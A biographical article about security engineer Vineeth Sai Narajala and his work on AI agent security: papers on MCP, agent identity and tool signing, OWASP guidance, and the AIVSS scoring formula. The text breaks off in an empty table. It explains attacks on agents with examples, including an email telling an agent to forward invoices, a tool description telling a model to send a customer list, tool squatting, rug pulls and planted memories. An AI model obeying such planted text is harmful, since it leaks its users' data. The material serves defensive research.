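# Vineeth Sai Narajala: career and work in AI agent security

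## Education and career in the public profiles

Vineeth Sai Narajala is a security engineer in the United States who specialises in AI agent security. He started in corporate security at the retailer Nordstrom, then spent nearly four years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where he reviewed databases and analytics software and later generative AI. He joined Meta in July 2025 and the networking company Cisco, his latest known employer, that November. Alongside these jobs, he has co-written papers on agent security and volunteered on security standards. Some pages shorten his name to Vineeth Sai.

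### Agents, prompt injection, MCP and OWASP

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and acts through software tools, often with little human oversight. The model only produces text. The software around it supplies a goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

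A chatbot tricked by an attacker usually produces bad text, which a person can still ignore. A tricked agent can act immediately, using whatever permissions its owner has granted, which are often broad. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, describes companies whose agents run code, query databases and change live systems.

The most common trick is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, if an agent is allowed to read its owner's mail and send replies, an attacker can, without needing a password, send a message telling any AI that reads it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent opens the message, and the model may treat the text as another instruction.

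Tenet Security, a start-up founded by two former Cisco researchers, markets a defence against attacks of this kind, so its figures warrant some caution. According to Riley, the company tested the attack in more than 100 corporate environments, hiding instructions in places such as emails, log entries and database records. Conventional security tools missed it because the agents were only doing what they had permission to do. That explanation is persuasive even if the figures are unreliable, since a tool that looks for forbidden actions would not flag permitted ones.

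In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Max Corbridge, who tests clients' systems by attacking them, compares the present to the early web, when companies adopted the technology much faster than they secured it and SQL injection was common. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. According to SE Radio, the leading AI laboratories regard the flaw as effectively unsolvable. Much of the practical work therefore goes into limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

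The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Tool providers run MCP servers, which on request send an application each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model uses those descriptions to choose a tool, so a deceptive description is another way to inject a prompt. The server itself can also be fake. In February 2026, according to Cisco's blog, security researchers discovered that a malware operation had cloned a genuine MCP server that connects AI assistants to health data from the Oura ring.

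Narajala has held posts since 2025 in the GenAI Security Project, which covers generative AI, including agents. The project is part of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. Volunteers write most of the guidance, and many of them work for technology companies. Software developers know OWASP best for its "Top 10" list of the main risks in web applications.

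### The University of Washington and Nordstrom

Narajala studied at the University of Washington in Seattle. The fullest account of his early years is a career profile that he appears to have written, copied on the talent-search site Stackforce. It lists a Bachelor of Science in Informatics, specializing in information assurance and cybersecurity, and a fellowship on a cybersecurity policy task force at the university's school of international studies.

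He held student jobs from December 2017 to August 2020. For the first year and a half he was a data analyst at the medical school, where he wrote add-ons for an image-analysis program and worked on large sets of MRI scans. In the summer of 2019 he spent two months at Nordstrom as a penetration tester, someone authorised to attack an organisation's systems to find weak points. He then became a teaching assistant in courses that included introductory programming and the ethics of data and privacy.

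He returned to Nordstrom in May 2020 and stayed until November 2021. According to the account at Stackforce, he worked mainly on threat intelligence, collecting and analysing information about likely attackers. He built the company's platform for this from open-source software, took malware apart to see how it worked, and traced attackers' infrastructure for signs that would reveal an intrusion. For three months in the winter of 2020–21 he also set up backup storage that nobody could alter or delete for a fixed period, to protect against ransomware. During much of 2021 he taught cybersecurity courses as an adjunct at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

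In his last months at Nordstrom, he worked on the build pipeline, the automated sequence that turns programmers' code into running software. He added scanners that check source code for flaws, test the program while it runs, and look for passwords left in the code. He also automated parts of threat modelling, which means systematically listing what can go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would prevent it. He mentions threat modelling in his descriptions of nearly every later job, and much of his published work on agents takes the form of threat models.

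### Amazon Web Services and the move into AI

Narajala joined AWS in November 2021 as an application security engineer, a job that mostly involves reviewing other teams' software before release. He began with database and data-processing services and Amazon's managed blockchain. After a promotion in December 2022, he covered analytics services, and by his own count he did threat modelling, design reviews and security testing for more than 150 feature launches.

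Several of those launches involved Spark, a system for processing very large datasets across many machines. He describes himself at Stackforce as a core security contributor to Membrane, which adds fine-grained access control to Spark so that a user can see some rows or columns of a table but not others. This is hard to enforce because users submit their own programs, and a program that runs next to the full dataset may bypass the filter. The system has to remove the forbidden data before the user's code can reach it. Agents raise a similar difficulty, since their owners also have to let unpredictable software work near data that it should only partly have access to.

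In June 2024 his title changed to Senior Generative AI Security Engineer, the first clear sign of AI in his career. He connects the job mainly with Amazon Q, an AI assistant for businesses and programmers, and Bedrock, a service through which AWS customers use language models from several companies. He lists four things he worked on: guardrails, which filter what goes into a model and what comes out; prompt-injection protections, which defend against planted text; compute isolation, which keeps one customer's or program's work separate from another's; and session management, which keeps users' conversations and logins separate.

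He also says he cut the time needed to launch a generative AI feature from three weeks to less than one by writing "Golden Paths", ready-made designs that already met the security rules. He cites no AWS figures for this and does not say how many launches it covers or who else worked on the designs.

Another item in the same list suggests how the change came about. Narajala worked on the security of an editor in QuickSight, Amazon's business-analytics product, that turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. A reviewer of such a feature has to know how databases control access and how a model can go wrong while writing the query. By then, he had spent two and a half years on the database side. It is reasonable to think he came to generative AI through a new feature in a familiar kind of product, though this is an inference from job descriptions. He has given no known interview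 or talk explaining the move.

His public work on AI security began about nine months after he started the job. He dates his OWASP role in agent security from March 2025, and his first papers on agents and MCP appeared that April, while he was still at AWS. The only evidence of his earlier AI security work is his own description of it.

### Meta and Cisco

Narajala became a Senior Security Engineer at Meta in New York in July 2025. None of the public profiles describes his duties there. His job title does not mention AI, and his papers and OWASP work from those months do not show what he did for Meta.

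Narajala's job at Cisco began in November 2025. Cisco gives his title as Senior Technical Lead for AI Security Research and says he leads work to secure AI systems across its networking, security and infrastructure products. He has also written for the company's blog. The projects he displays most prominently on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, are security scanners from Cisco's AI Defense group.

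### Where the profiles disagree

The profiles list Narajala's employers in the same order but differ on when each job ended. His GitHub page is the best starting point because, as of August 2026, it gave dates for every job since 2020.

| Job | Narajala on GitHub | Stackforce | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordstrom | May 2020 – Nov 2021 | May 2020 – Nov 2021, plus summer 2019 | no entry |
| AWS, application security | Nov 2021 – Jun 2024 | Nov 2021 – Jun 2025 | no entry |
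| AWS, generative AI security | Jun 2024 – Jul 2025 | Jun 2024 – Jul 2025 | before Cisco, no dates |
| Meta | Jul 2025 – "Present" | Jul 2025 – "Present" | before Cisco, no dates |
| Cisco | Nov 2025 – "Present" | no entry | current job |

The public profiles give different end dates for Narajala's application security job at AWS, probably because of a mistyped year. The Stackforce profile shows the job continuing for a full year after the promotion that should have ended it. The GitHub profile gives the date as June 2024, which removes the overlap.

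The GitHub table lists Narajala as working for Meta and Cisco at the same time, but the headline on the same page includes "Ex-Meta". A short biography at Patchwork, a site about AI standards, also includes "Ex-Meta" and lists Cisco as his only current employer. Cisco's own page lists Meta among his earlier jobs. He most likely left Meta around the time he joined Cisco and never corrected the table. He would then have spent about four months at Meta, but no profile gives a leaving date.

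The Stackforce page is unreliable on Narajala's recent work. Its job lengths are calculated up to March 2026, four months after he started at Cisco, but it omits that job. A summary near the top still lists him at AWS, and the heading, "DevOps Manager", matches none of the jobs below it. The site seems to have recalculated the job lengths without updating the text. The page is still useful for the detail it gives on what Narajala says he did at Nordstrom and AWS.

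The dates and titles in Narajala's profiles are easier to trust than the descriptions of his work. On GitHub he writes that he "pioneered" generative AI security practices for Amazon Q and Bedrock. Amazon had released both products before he took the generative AI title in June 2024, so other people had presumably already set some security rules for them, unless he was working on them before then. He may well have written important standards, but the word "pioneered" doesn't show how much of the work was his.

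The Cisco page is good evidence of Narajala's employer and title, but it is not an independent assessment. Its list of his skills (guardrails, prompt-injection protections, compute isolation, secure token management) matches the one on GitHub almost word for word, and three of the four items also appear in his description of the AWS job. One person, most likely Narajala, very probably wrote the original text. The same caution applies where Cisco calls him "a recognized thought leader" and credits him with several peer-reviewed papers. His own list of twelve papers gives the venue for all of them as arXiv, a public archive that does not send papers to reviewers.

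It is uncertain whether Narajala still works at Cisco. The best evidence is Cisco's own page, which still gave his title there in April 2026. His GitHub page listed the job as "Present" in August 2026, but it had the same text in February. Even the citation counts beside his papers, which normally rise, were unchanged, so he had probably not updated the page in those six months. No known public record from late 2026 confirms that he still has the job or shows that he has left.

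## The 2025 papers and their co-authors

Narajala's papers are firmer evidence than his job descriptions, because anyone can read them and each one lists all its authors. His publication list has twelve papers, all from 2025. The seven most cited date from his last months at AWS, and most of them deal with how software can distinguish a genuine tool or agent from a fake.

### The co-authors

Narajala wrote six of the seven papers with Idan Habler, his most frequent co-author. Habler was then researching attacks on AI systems at Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, and later joined Narajala in writing for Cisco's blog.

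Ken Huang co-authored four of Narajala's 2025 papers. Huang heads the company DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the AI safety working groups of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance. Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO, a threat modelling method, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* two months before the first of the four papers appeared. At least three of the four use it.

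Two other people each wrote one paper with Narajala. Manish Bhatt, who worked in security at Kuiper, Amazon's satellite-internet project, is the first-named author of ETDI, a proposal to stop tools from changing unnoticed. Om Narayan is the co-author of *Securing Agentic AI*, a general threat model for agents.

### MCP and the seven layers of MAESTRO

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* is the earliest and most cited of the seven papers. It advises large companies on how to use MCP safely. Narajala and Habler posted it on 11 April 2025 and revised it three weeks later.

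They use MAESTRO to look for threats in each of seven layers of an agent system: the language model, the data it uses, the software that turns the model into an agent, the underlying servers and networks, the monitoring, the security and compliance controls, and the surrounding world of people, tools and other agents. A fake MCP server is a threat in the last layer, while logs too thin to reconstruct an attack are a monitoring problem. Prompt injection spans the model, the data and the agent software, so no single team in a company is likely to be responsible for it.

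The 2025 papers discuss tool poisoning more than any other threat. In this attack, an attacker falsifies a tool's description or identity so that a model or user trusts and calls it. For example, a currency converter's description could contain an instruction to include the user's customer list with every request. The user sees only a converter, but the model reads the full description and may send the list.

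Narajala and Habler propose several defences against this, assuming that any one of them can fail. Before approving the converter, the company scans its description for suspicious instructions and has people review it. A digital signature on the approved description reveals later edits. Credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what the task needs may keep the tool from reaching the customer list. If the tool still gets the list, a filter on outgoing data may block it. They also propose many other controls, including separate network zones and written procedures for responding to an attack.

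The paper is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show which controls matter most. The authors drew on earlier research, the MCP specification and known weaknesses in similar technology, and ranked the risks by judgement. They call their validation "primarily conceptual and scenario-based". They concede that implementing all the controls takes considerable expertise and money, so most companies would have to choose among them. The narrow credentials look like a better choice than the scan for suspicious wording, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction but gains little from a tool that cannot reach the data.

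### Nine threats to agents

*Securing Agentic AI*, also from April 2025, covers all kinds of AI agents. Narajala and Narayan describe nine threats in five groups, in a framework they call ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents).

| Part of the system | Threats |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and goals | Misleading the agent's reasoning; corrupting its goals or shifting them gradually |
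| Memory | Planting false information that the agent later relies on |
| Actions | Getting the agent to exceed its permissions; exhausting its computing resources |
| Trust | Faking an identity; using the agent to deceive people |
| Oversight | Flooding reviewers with minor alerts; hiding who did what |

Some of these threats, such as overloading computers and faking identities, existed long before agents. The memory threat is more specific to agents. In the paper's example, an attacker plants a false exception to a security rule in an agent's knowledge base. The agent then classifies a break-in as permitted and logs that conclusion, which it later treats as evidence. By then the false belief no longer depends on the planted text, and an investigator may have to go back weeks to find the cause.

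The defences go by the name SHIELD, after their initials:

- **Segmentation** separates the agent's parts, so that a break-in at one does not spread.
- **Heuristic monitoring** looks for unusual behaviour.
- **Integrity verification** checks code, data and memory for tampering.
- **Escalation control** grants extra permissions only when a task needs them.
- **Logging immutability** keeps records that nobody can alter.
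- **Decentralised oversight** divides approval among several reviewers.

Some of the defences only partly address the threats they are matched with. Narajala and Narayan assign integrity verification to the memory threat, but this can confirm only that a memory is unchanged since the agent saved it. It would catch an outsider who altered stored data, but would do little about the false conclusion in the example, because the agent wrote that itself in the normal way.

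The risk ratings are not much help in setting priorities either, because the authors rate seven of the nine threats as high or very high in likelihood. The likelihood scale they define has no "very high" level, and one of their ratings for difficulty of detection is also off its scale. An outside editor would probably have caught these small errors. Seven practitioners reviewed the framework, but nobody tested it by attacking working agents, which the authors leave to future research.

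### Fake tools and agent identity

In *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) coined the term *tool squatting* for attacks on AI agents in which someone registers or presents a tool deceptively. They named it by analogy with fraudsters registering web addresses that resemble a bank's. It overlaps with tool poisoning. In one of their examples, an employee edits the description of an internal sales-data tool so that agents also send the data to an outside "backup" service. In another, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner that plants backdoors in the code it scans.

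They propose a company registry to which only administrators can add tools and agents. It gives each tool a trust score, based on factors such as its version and known vulnerabilities, and issues short-lived credentials when an agent needs the tool. A rogue administrator could still add a malicious tool. Requiring two people to approve each tool would help, but they mention this only as one of several options. The trust score would not help much, since a malicious tool can be up to date.

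Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for how agents communicate with one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a predictable web address that lists what the agent can do and how to log in to it. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies MAESTRO to the protocol and recommends ways to build on it safely. An attacker might put a forged card on a look-alike domain to collect tasks meant for the real agent, or capture a genuine request and resend it so that, for instance, a payment goes out twice.

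*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a directory of AI agents that could make forged identities harder to use. It is modelled on DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. An agent registers a name that includes its function, provider and version, and receives a certificate that ties the name to a cryptographic key. When another agent looks up the name, the directory checks the certificate before returning the address. This check establishes whose agent it is, but an agent with a valid certificate may still behave badly.

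ANS is also part of a larger scheme that Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025). "Zero trust" means checking every request, even one from inside a company's own network. They argue that existing login standards are designed for a single user or program and handle delegation badly. If a person's financial-planning agent creates a second agent to study the market and a third to reduce taxes, it is unclear how much of that person's authority each new agent should inherit. They would give every agent its own credentials, recording its origin, abilities and links to the agent that created it, and let a company revoke an agent's access everywhere at once.

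ANS has had the clearest practical effect of these designs. In May 2025, Huang and colleagues submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but the draft has since expired. That November the domain-name company GoDaddy released a test version of an ANS service based on the proposal, according to Huang's newsletter (kenhuangus, in *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*). Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, rebuilt the design around ordinary domain names and added a log whose past entries nobody can change. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. The name and basic idea came from the 2025 authors, but Courtney works for GoDaddy and the new version differs so much from the original that it is hard to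 say how much of the credit is theirs.

### ETDI and the rug pull

A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) illustrate it with an imaginary tool called Daily Wallpaper. The user allows it to connect to the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, alters the code so it also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The name and version number stay the same, so nothing prompts the user's software to ask for permission again.

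ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would add several checks to MCP. First, the provider uses a private key, which only it holds, to sign the tool's definition: its name, description, version, data formats and required permissions. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The user's MCP client, the part of an AI application that connects to MCP servers, checks it before showing the tool to the user or the model. An impostor can copy Daily Wallpaper's description word for word but cannot sign it as the real provider, as long as the client has the right public key.

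When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version number and a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The next time the client checks the tool, it asks the user to approve it again if the version is newer or if the text has changed under the same version number. If Daily Wallpaper 1.1 declares that it needs to read documents, for example, the user sees the odd request and can refuse it. If an intruder without the private key edits the definition, the signature check fails and the client rejects the tool. The paper leaves the handling of older versions to local policy, which is a weakness because an attacker could offer an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

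They then add OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account or service without sharing a password. A trusted identity service issues a token that lists what a particular version of the tool may do, and can cancel the token if something goes wrong. They also add a policy engine, a program that applies written access rules to each call based on the tool, the action, the file or account involved, and circumstances such as the time and the user's location. One rule could let Daily Wallpaper set the desktop picture but never open the Documents folder.

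All this works best when the provider declares the change. In the paper's example, the provider changes only the code on the server. The signed definition stays the same, so the signature is still valid, the hash matches, and the client does not ask the user for approval again. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition could also include a hash of the tool's interface contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. This hash would reveal a new kind of request, but Daily Wallpaper can start searching a folder without changing how other programs call it.

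The policy engine could still prevent the theft if the tool had to go through it to reach the files, but a program with the user's own file access could open the folder directly. The authors recognise this limitation and want someone to certify that servers and clients send every access through the engine. A sandbox, which confines a program to the files it has been given, would be a more direct safeguard. Narajala and Habler had already recommended sandboxes in April, along with monitoring for unexpected network connections. ETDI needs a similar safeguard alongside it because a signed definition is only the provider's promise about what the code will do.

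ANS has the same gap. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate remains valid. They would require a new registration for every change, but this again depends on the supplier disclosing the change.

To show that ETDI was feasible, the authors posted a modified version of MCP's Python software to Narajala's GitHub account, which suggests he did at least some of the programming. They report no attempts to attack it and no measurements of the delay the checks add.

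MCP is not known to have adopted ETDI. Its November 2025 specification uses OAuth to control access to servers, as MCP did before ETDI appeared, and lets servers announce changes to their tool lists. It does not require providers to sign tool definitions or clients to seek approval again after a change.

### Authorship and peer review

The table lists each paper's authors in order, with the citation counts from Narajala's GitHub page. The counts date from February 2026 or earlier.

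| Subject of the paper | Authors | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Security for MCP | Narajala, Habler | 47 |
| A2A | Habler, Huang, Narajala, Prashant Kulkarni | 40 |
| Threats to agents | Narajala, Narayan | 30 |
| Tool squatting | Narajala, Huang, Habler | 18 |
| Zero-trust identity | Huang, Narajala and eight others, including Habler | 15 |
| ANS | Huang, Narajala, Habler, Akram Sheriff | 15 |
| ETDI | Bhatt, Narajala, Habler | 8 |

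Narajala is first author of three papers, and the order of names understates his part in two more. The A2A paper states that its four authors contributed equally, and ETDI describes Bhatt and Narajala as "co-equal" primary authors. His share of the work on the ANS and identity papers is harder to judge, because Huang is first author of both and the second of ten authors may have done a great deal of work or very little.

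At least five of the papers carry a note that the work is unrelated to his position at AWS. They are therefore good evidence of his interests and knowledge in 2025 but provide little information about what he built there. They also do not confirm his job title. Four bylines place him in "Proactive Security". The identity paper, from May 2025, lists him as an application security engineer, although by his own account he had by then been a senior generative AI security engineer for almost a year. The byline may use a broader job category.

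The seven papers are mainly designs and threat analyses, so their value depends more on their reasoning than on test results. It is unclear how many of them had independent reviewers who could check that reasoning. The list on Narajala's GitHub page names only arXiv, but the ANS paper appeared at ICAIC 2026, a conference of the engineering association IEEE, according to Courtney and colleagues, who include all four ANS authors. No later venue is known for the other six. *A2ABreak*, a security study of A2A from September 2026, still cites the A2A paper as a preprint, although researchers often do this even after a paper has been published elsewhere. Unless more publications come to light, the "several" peer-reviewed papers on Cisco's page are an overstatement.

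## Work for OWASP and conference talks

Narajala has also worked on guidance that OWASP publishes under its own name. Dozens of volunteers may work on one of these documents, so a person's role is often the best clue to how much they contributed.

### How the projects are organised

Anyone can join the GenAI Security Project, which had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, according to OWASP (2026). Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, a board approves budgets and appoints leaders, and it votes with a core team on proposals for new initiatives. Each initiative has leads who set its goals, coordinate the volunteers and report to the core team. Most decisions need no vote, because a proposal can go ahead if nobody objects within 72 hours. Only the board, the core team and the initiative leads have binding votes.

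OWASP launched the Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024 to write guidance on AI agents. The initiative divides its work among smaller groups called workstreams, each with its own lead. Its publications include a Top 10 list of risks in agent applications and guides to building and using MCP servers. Its review group has eleven experts from organisations such as Microsoft, Oracle and the US standards agency NIST.

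AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of weaknesses in AI agents. It has its own website, leaders and list of ten core risks, which differs from the initiative's Top 10.

### Narajala's posts

Cisco's page about Narajala gives him two OWASP posts: co-lead of AIVSS, and workstream co-lead for agentic application security.

Narajala's role as an AIVSS co-lead is well supported. Huang announced version 0.5 in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* and named four co-leads, under a heading that also calls them lead authors: Huang, Narajala, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, and Bhavya Gupta, an information security officer at Stanford University. Huang has co-written papers with Narajala and so is not a neutral source, but a fellow co-lead would know who held the role. The announcement has no clear date, but it lists Narajala at AWS, so it probably describes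 the team before he left the company in July 2025.

Huang also lists about 50 founding members of AIVSS, including Habler, Bhatt, Narayan, Kulkarni and Sheriff, who all co-authored 2025 papers with Narajala. Because some of the same people worked on both the papers and the scoring system, agreement between the papers and the system is not independent support for either.

Narajala's workstream post is harder to confirm. In August 2026, OWASP's Agentic AI Security Initiative page listed seven workstream leads, including Habler but not Narajala. He may have stepped down by then, or the page may leave out some co-leads.

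He is also not among the 39 contributors to OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the initiative's main list of threats, which names John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario as co-leads. This is weaker evidence against him, because the threat list came out before an April 2025 guide that builds on it, and Narajala says his OWASP role began only that March.

Narajala writes on GitHub that he co-leads OWASP "initiatives". Under the GenAI project's rules, an initiative lead holds a senior post with a binding vote, and the rules do not mention workstream leads. He is probably using "initiatives" loosely to cover AIVSS and his workstream.

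### The guides

Narajala lists four OWASP documents from 2025: two guides to agent security, the AIVSS scoring document and a guide to data security.

Both agent guides build on the threat list in OWASP's *Agentic AI*, which describes 17 threats and applies them to imaginary systems. In one example, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims to an agent that processes employees' expenses. The agent flags them at first, but it learns from past cases and eventually treats them as normal. A team using the list would examine its own system in the same way, then check whether its defences are good enough.

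OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) considers these threats in systems where several agents work together. In the expense example, an attacker who takes over a company's human-resources agent can use it to grant false pay rises, which the payroll system will pay because it trusts that agent. The payroll system might pass a security review on its own, so reviewers also have to examine what each part of the system accepts from the others.

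OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) gives technical recommendations for designing, building and deploying agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* lists software developers, machine-learning engineers and security staff among the guide's intended readers.

Such builders face the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent has more access than the person using it. Someone with no right to query a database may be able to trick the agent into doing it for them. In *Agentic AI*, OWASP advises builders to give the agent only the permissions it needs and to check that the person making the request is entitled to the result. This resembles the advice on narrow credentials in Narajala and Habler's MCP paper.

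The fourth document, *LLM and GenAI Data Security Best Practices*, is about protecting data in systems that use language models. In November 2026 OWASP listed a second version of the 2025 guide to securing agentic applications and the second part of a new edition of the 2025 data security guide.

Narajala lists the title and year of each document but not what he contributed, and OWASP's web pages for the two agent guides don't list authors. OWASP's policy is to name contributors and reviewers inside each publication, but a person named there may have contributed anything from a few comments to whole chapters. The acknowledgements in the current AIVSS document take up about ten pages.

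His research clearly appears in one part of the AIVSS document, the section on tool misuse, where OWASP describes tool squatting and cites the paper he wrote about it with Huang and Habler.

### How AIVSS scores a weakness

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow. AIVSS starts from that score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection flaw, which is dangerous in a simple reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

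Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, presented the current version that March. The calculation has five steps:

1. Score the flaw with version 4.0 of CVSS. Call the result B.
2. Rate the agent on ten factors, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and add them up to get F. The factors are its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its reliance on ordinary language for instructions, its use of information about its surroundings, its unpredictability, the difficulty of tracing its decisions, its long-term memory, its ability to switch identities, its links to other agents and its ability to modify itself.
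3. Choose a threat multiplier, T. It is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
4. Calculate the uplift, the amount the agent adds to the score: (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T.
5. Add the uplift to B and multiply by a mitigation factor: 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that have passed realistic tests. Round to one decimal place.

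A final score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent does public relations for a company. A disgruntled employee plants false material in the database the agent uses as memory, and the agent leaks internal information. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, partly because the attacker needs inside access. The agent scores 7.5 on the ten factors, including the maximum for acting without approval and for long-term memory. With the default multiplier, the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06. This brings the total to 8.9 and moves the flaw from Medium to High. The example assumes weak defences, and strong ones would reduce the score to 5.9.

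When the uplift accounts for much of the score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or requiring more human approval, rather than focusing on the original flaw. This advice is useful because prompt injection has no dependable patch.

### Problems with the scores

No outside critique of the AIVSS formula is known, but OWASP acknowledges several limits. The scores rank weaknesses but do not measure the distance between them, so a step from 5 to 6 need not equal a step from 9 to 10. Users should therefore never average scores, and should treat two scores in the same band as equal. The project team chose the 0.67 for strong defences by agreement and intends to adjust it when companies report how well their defences work. The team is also developing a decision-tree method to help companies decide how to act on a score.

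The bands that teams are advised to rely on do not separate the worked examples very well. The CVSS scores of the ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, but after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High, so a team following the advice would have to treat those seven as equally urgent. Ordinary cases may spread out more, because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed weak defences for its examples. Still, the formula itself pushes scores together, since it closes part of the gap between each flaw's score and the maximum of 10.

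A small disagreement about one factor can also move a weakness into another severity band. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools and the flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS, but its final score is 7.1, just inside the High band. OWASP gives full marks for self-modification because the assistant changes its own goal, but under the scoring guide, full marks are only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write or run code. An assessor could reasonably give 0.5 instead, which would lower the final score to 6.7, in the Medium band.

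Another odd result is that the mitigation factor can bring the final score well below the CVSS score when defences are strong, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the agent adds risk. The tool misuse example starts at 9.4 and would fall to 6.6. This is defensible, since a CVSS base score does not account for a company's own defences, but it means a lower AIVSS score does not show that the agent has made the flaw less dangerous. OWASP warns users not to compare the two kinds of score directly.

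These faults are in a version still below 1.0, and OWASP invites corrections. It is uncertain how much they reflect on Narajala, because the four co-leads have not said who designed the formula.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, assessed 16 security frameworks, including two that Narajala worked on, against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage score, at 65.3%. The researchers treated ATFAA and SHIELD, the threat model and defences from Narajala and Narayan's paper, as a single framework, and judged it the most specific about agent system design among the frameworks from outside OWASP.

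The same paper reports that no framework achieved majority coverage of any of its nine threat categories, despite the 65.3% score. The three-point scale probably explains the difference. The published averages fit a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework gets 1 for a threat it ignores. An average of 1.96 would then be 65.3% of the maximum, but a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33.3%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, 1.96 is only 48% of the way to the top. It is also just below 2, the lowest average that Nguyen and colleagues expected of a framework.

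The way they made the list of threats is another reason for caution. They first wrote an 86-chapter description of how agent systems work, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in AI agents did the first review, and the authors removed or revised candidates that were redundant, wrong or outside the subject. They later organised the threats into the 193 used for scoring.

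Many of the threats are plausible. In one, a person approves a step labelled "Update customer record" without seeing that it makes direct changes to a live database. But a model can easily produce many variations on one idea, and each threat counts separately. Three of the threats under tool use, for example, are about approval screens or dashboards that hide what an agent is doing, so how well a framework deals with that one problem could raise or lower its score on all three.

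The prompts also favoured frameworks written for agents. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, including in NIST's publications. That suits a study of multi-agent systems, but it puts general guidance at a disadvantage because the list leaves out much of what such guidance covers. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the OWASP initiative discusses more of these threats than the alternatives, but it does not measure whether systems built with the initiative's advice are harder to attack.

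Narajala can take only a small part of the credit for the initiative's first place, because its main threat list does not name him and many other people wrote its guides. The result for ATFAA and SHIELD reflects his own work more closely, as that paper had only two authors.

### Conference talks

Narajala describes himself as a regular speaker at security conferences. He lists the RSA Conference in San Francisco, one of the industry's largest events; OWASP's Global AppSec conference in Boston; CypherCon in Milwaukee; and volunteer-run BSides conferences in Harrisburg, Austin, Seattle and Baltimore.

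The only known evidence for these talks is Narajala's own biography, which gives no titles, dates or co-speakers. No known conference programme, slides or recording shows what he argued. The talks may have presented the threat models and MCP defences in his papers, but some could equally date from his earlier work on cloud security. They did not necessarily represent OWASP's position, since OWASP allows only the GenAI project's officers and designated speakers to speak on the project's behalf.

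## Scanners, research and blog posts at Cisco

Narajala's papers and OWASP guides are mostly advice on what to check, and at Cisco he has also worked on software that does some of the checking. The three projects he pins on GitHub, MCP Scanner, A2A Scanner and Skill Scanner, are free, open-source programs that look for threats in the things an agent relies on. Two of the scanners can send material to AI Defense, a commercial Cisco product, for further analysis.

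### What the scanners check

All three use pattern rules and, if the user chooses, a language model as a judge. Pattern rules search for known warning signs, such as a command that collects passwords. They run quickly and need little computing power, but can miss an attack written in a new way. A language model can assess what text or code seems meant to do, but it reads text the attacker chose, so the attacker may be able to mislead it too.

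| Scanner | What goes in | Other checks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
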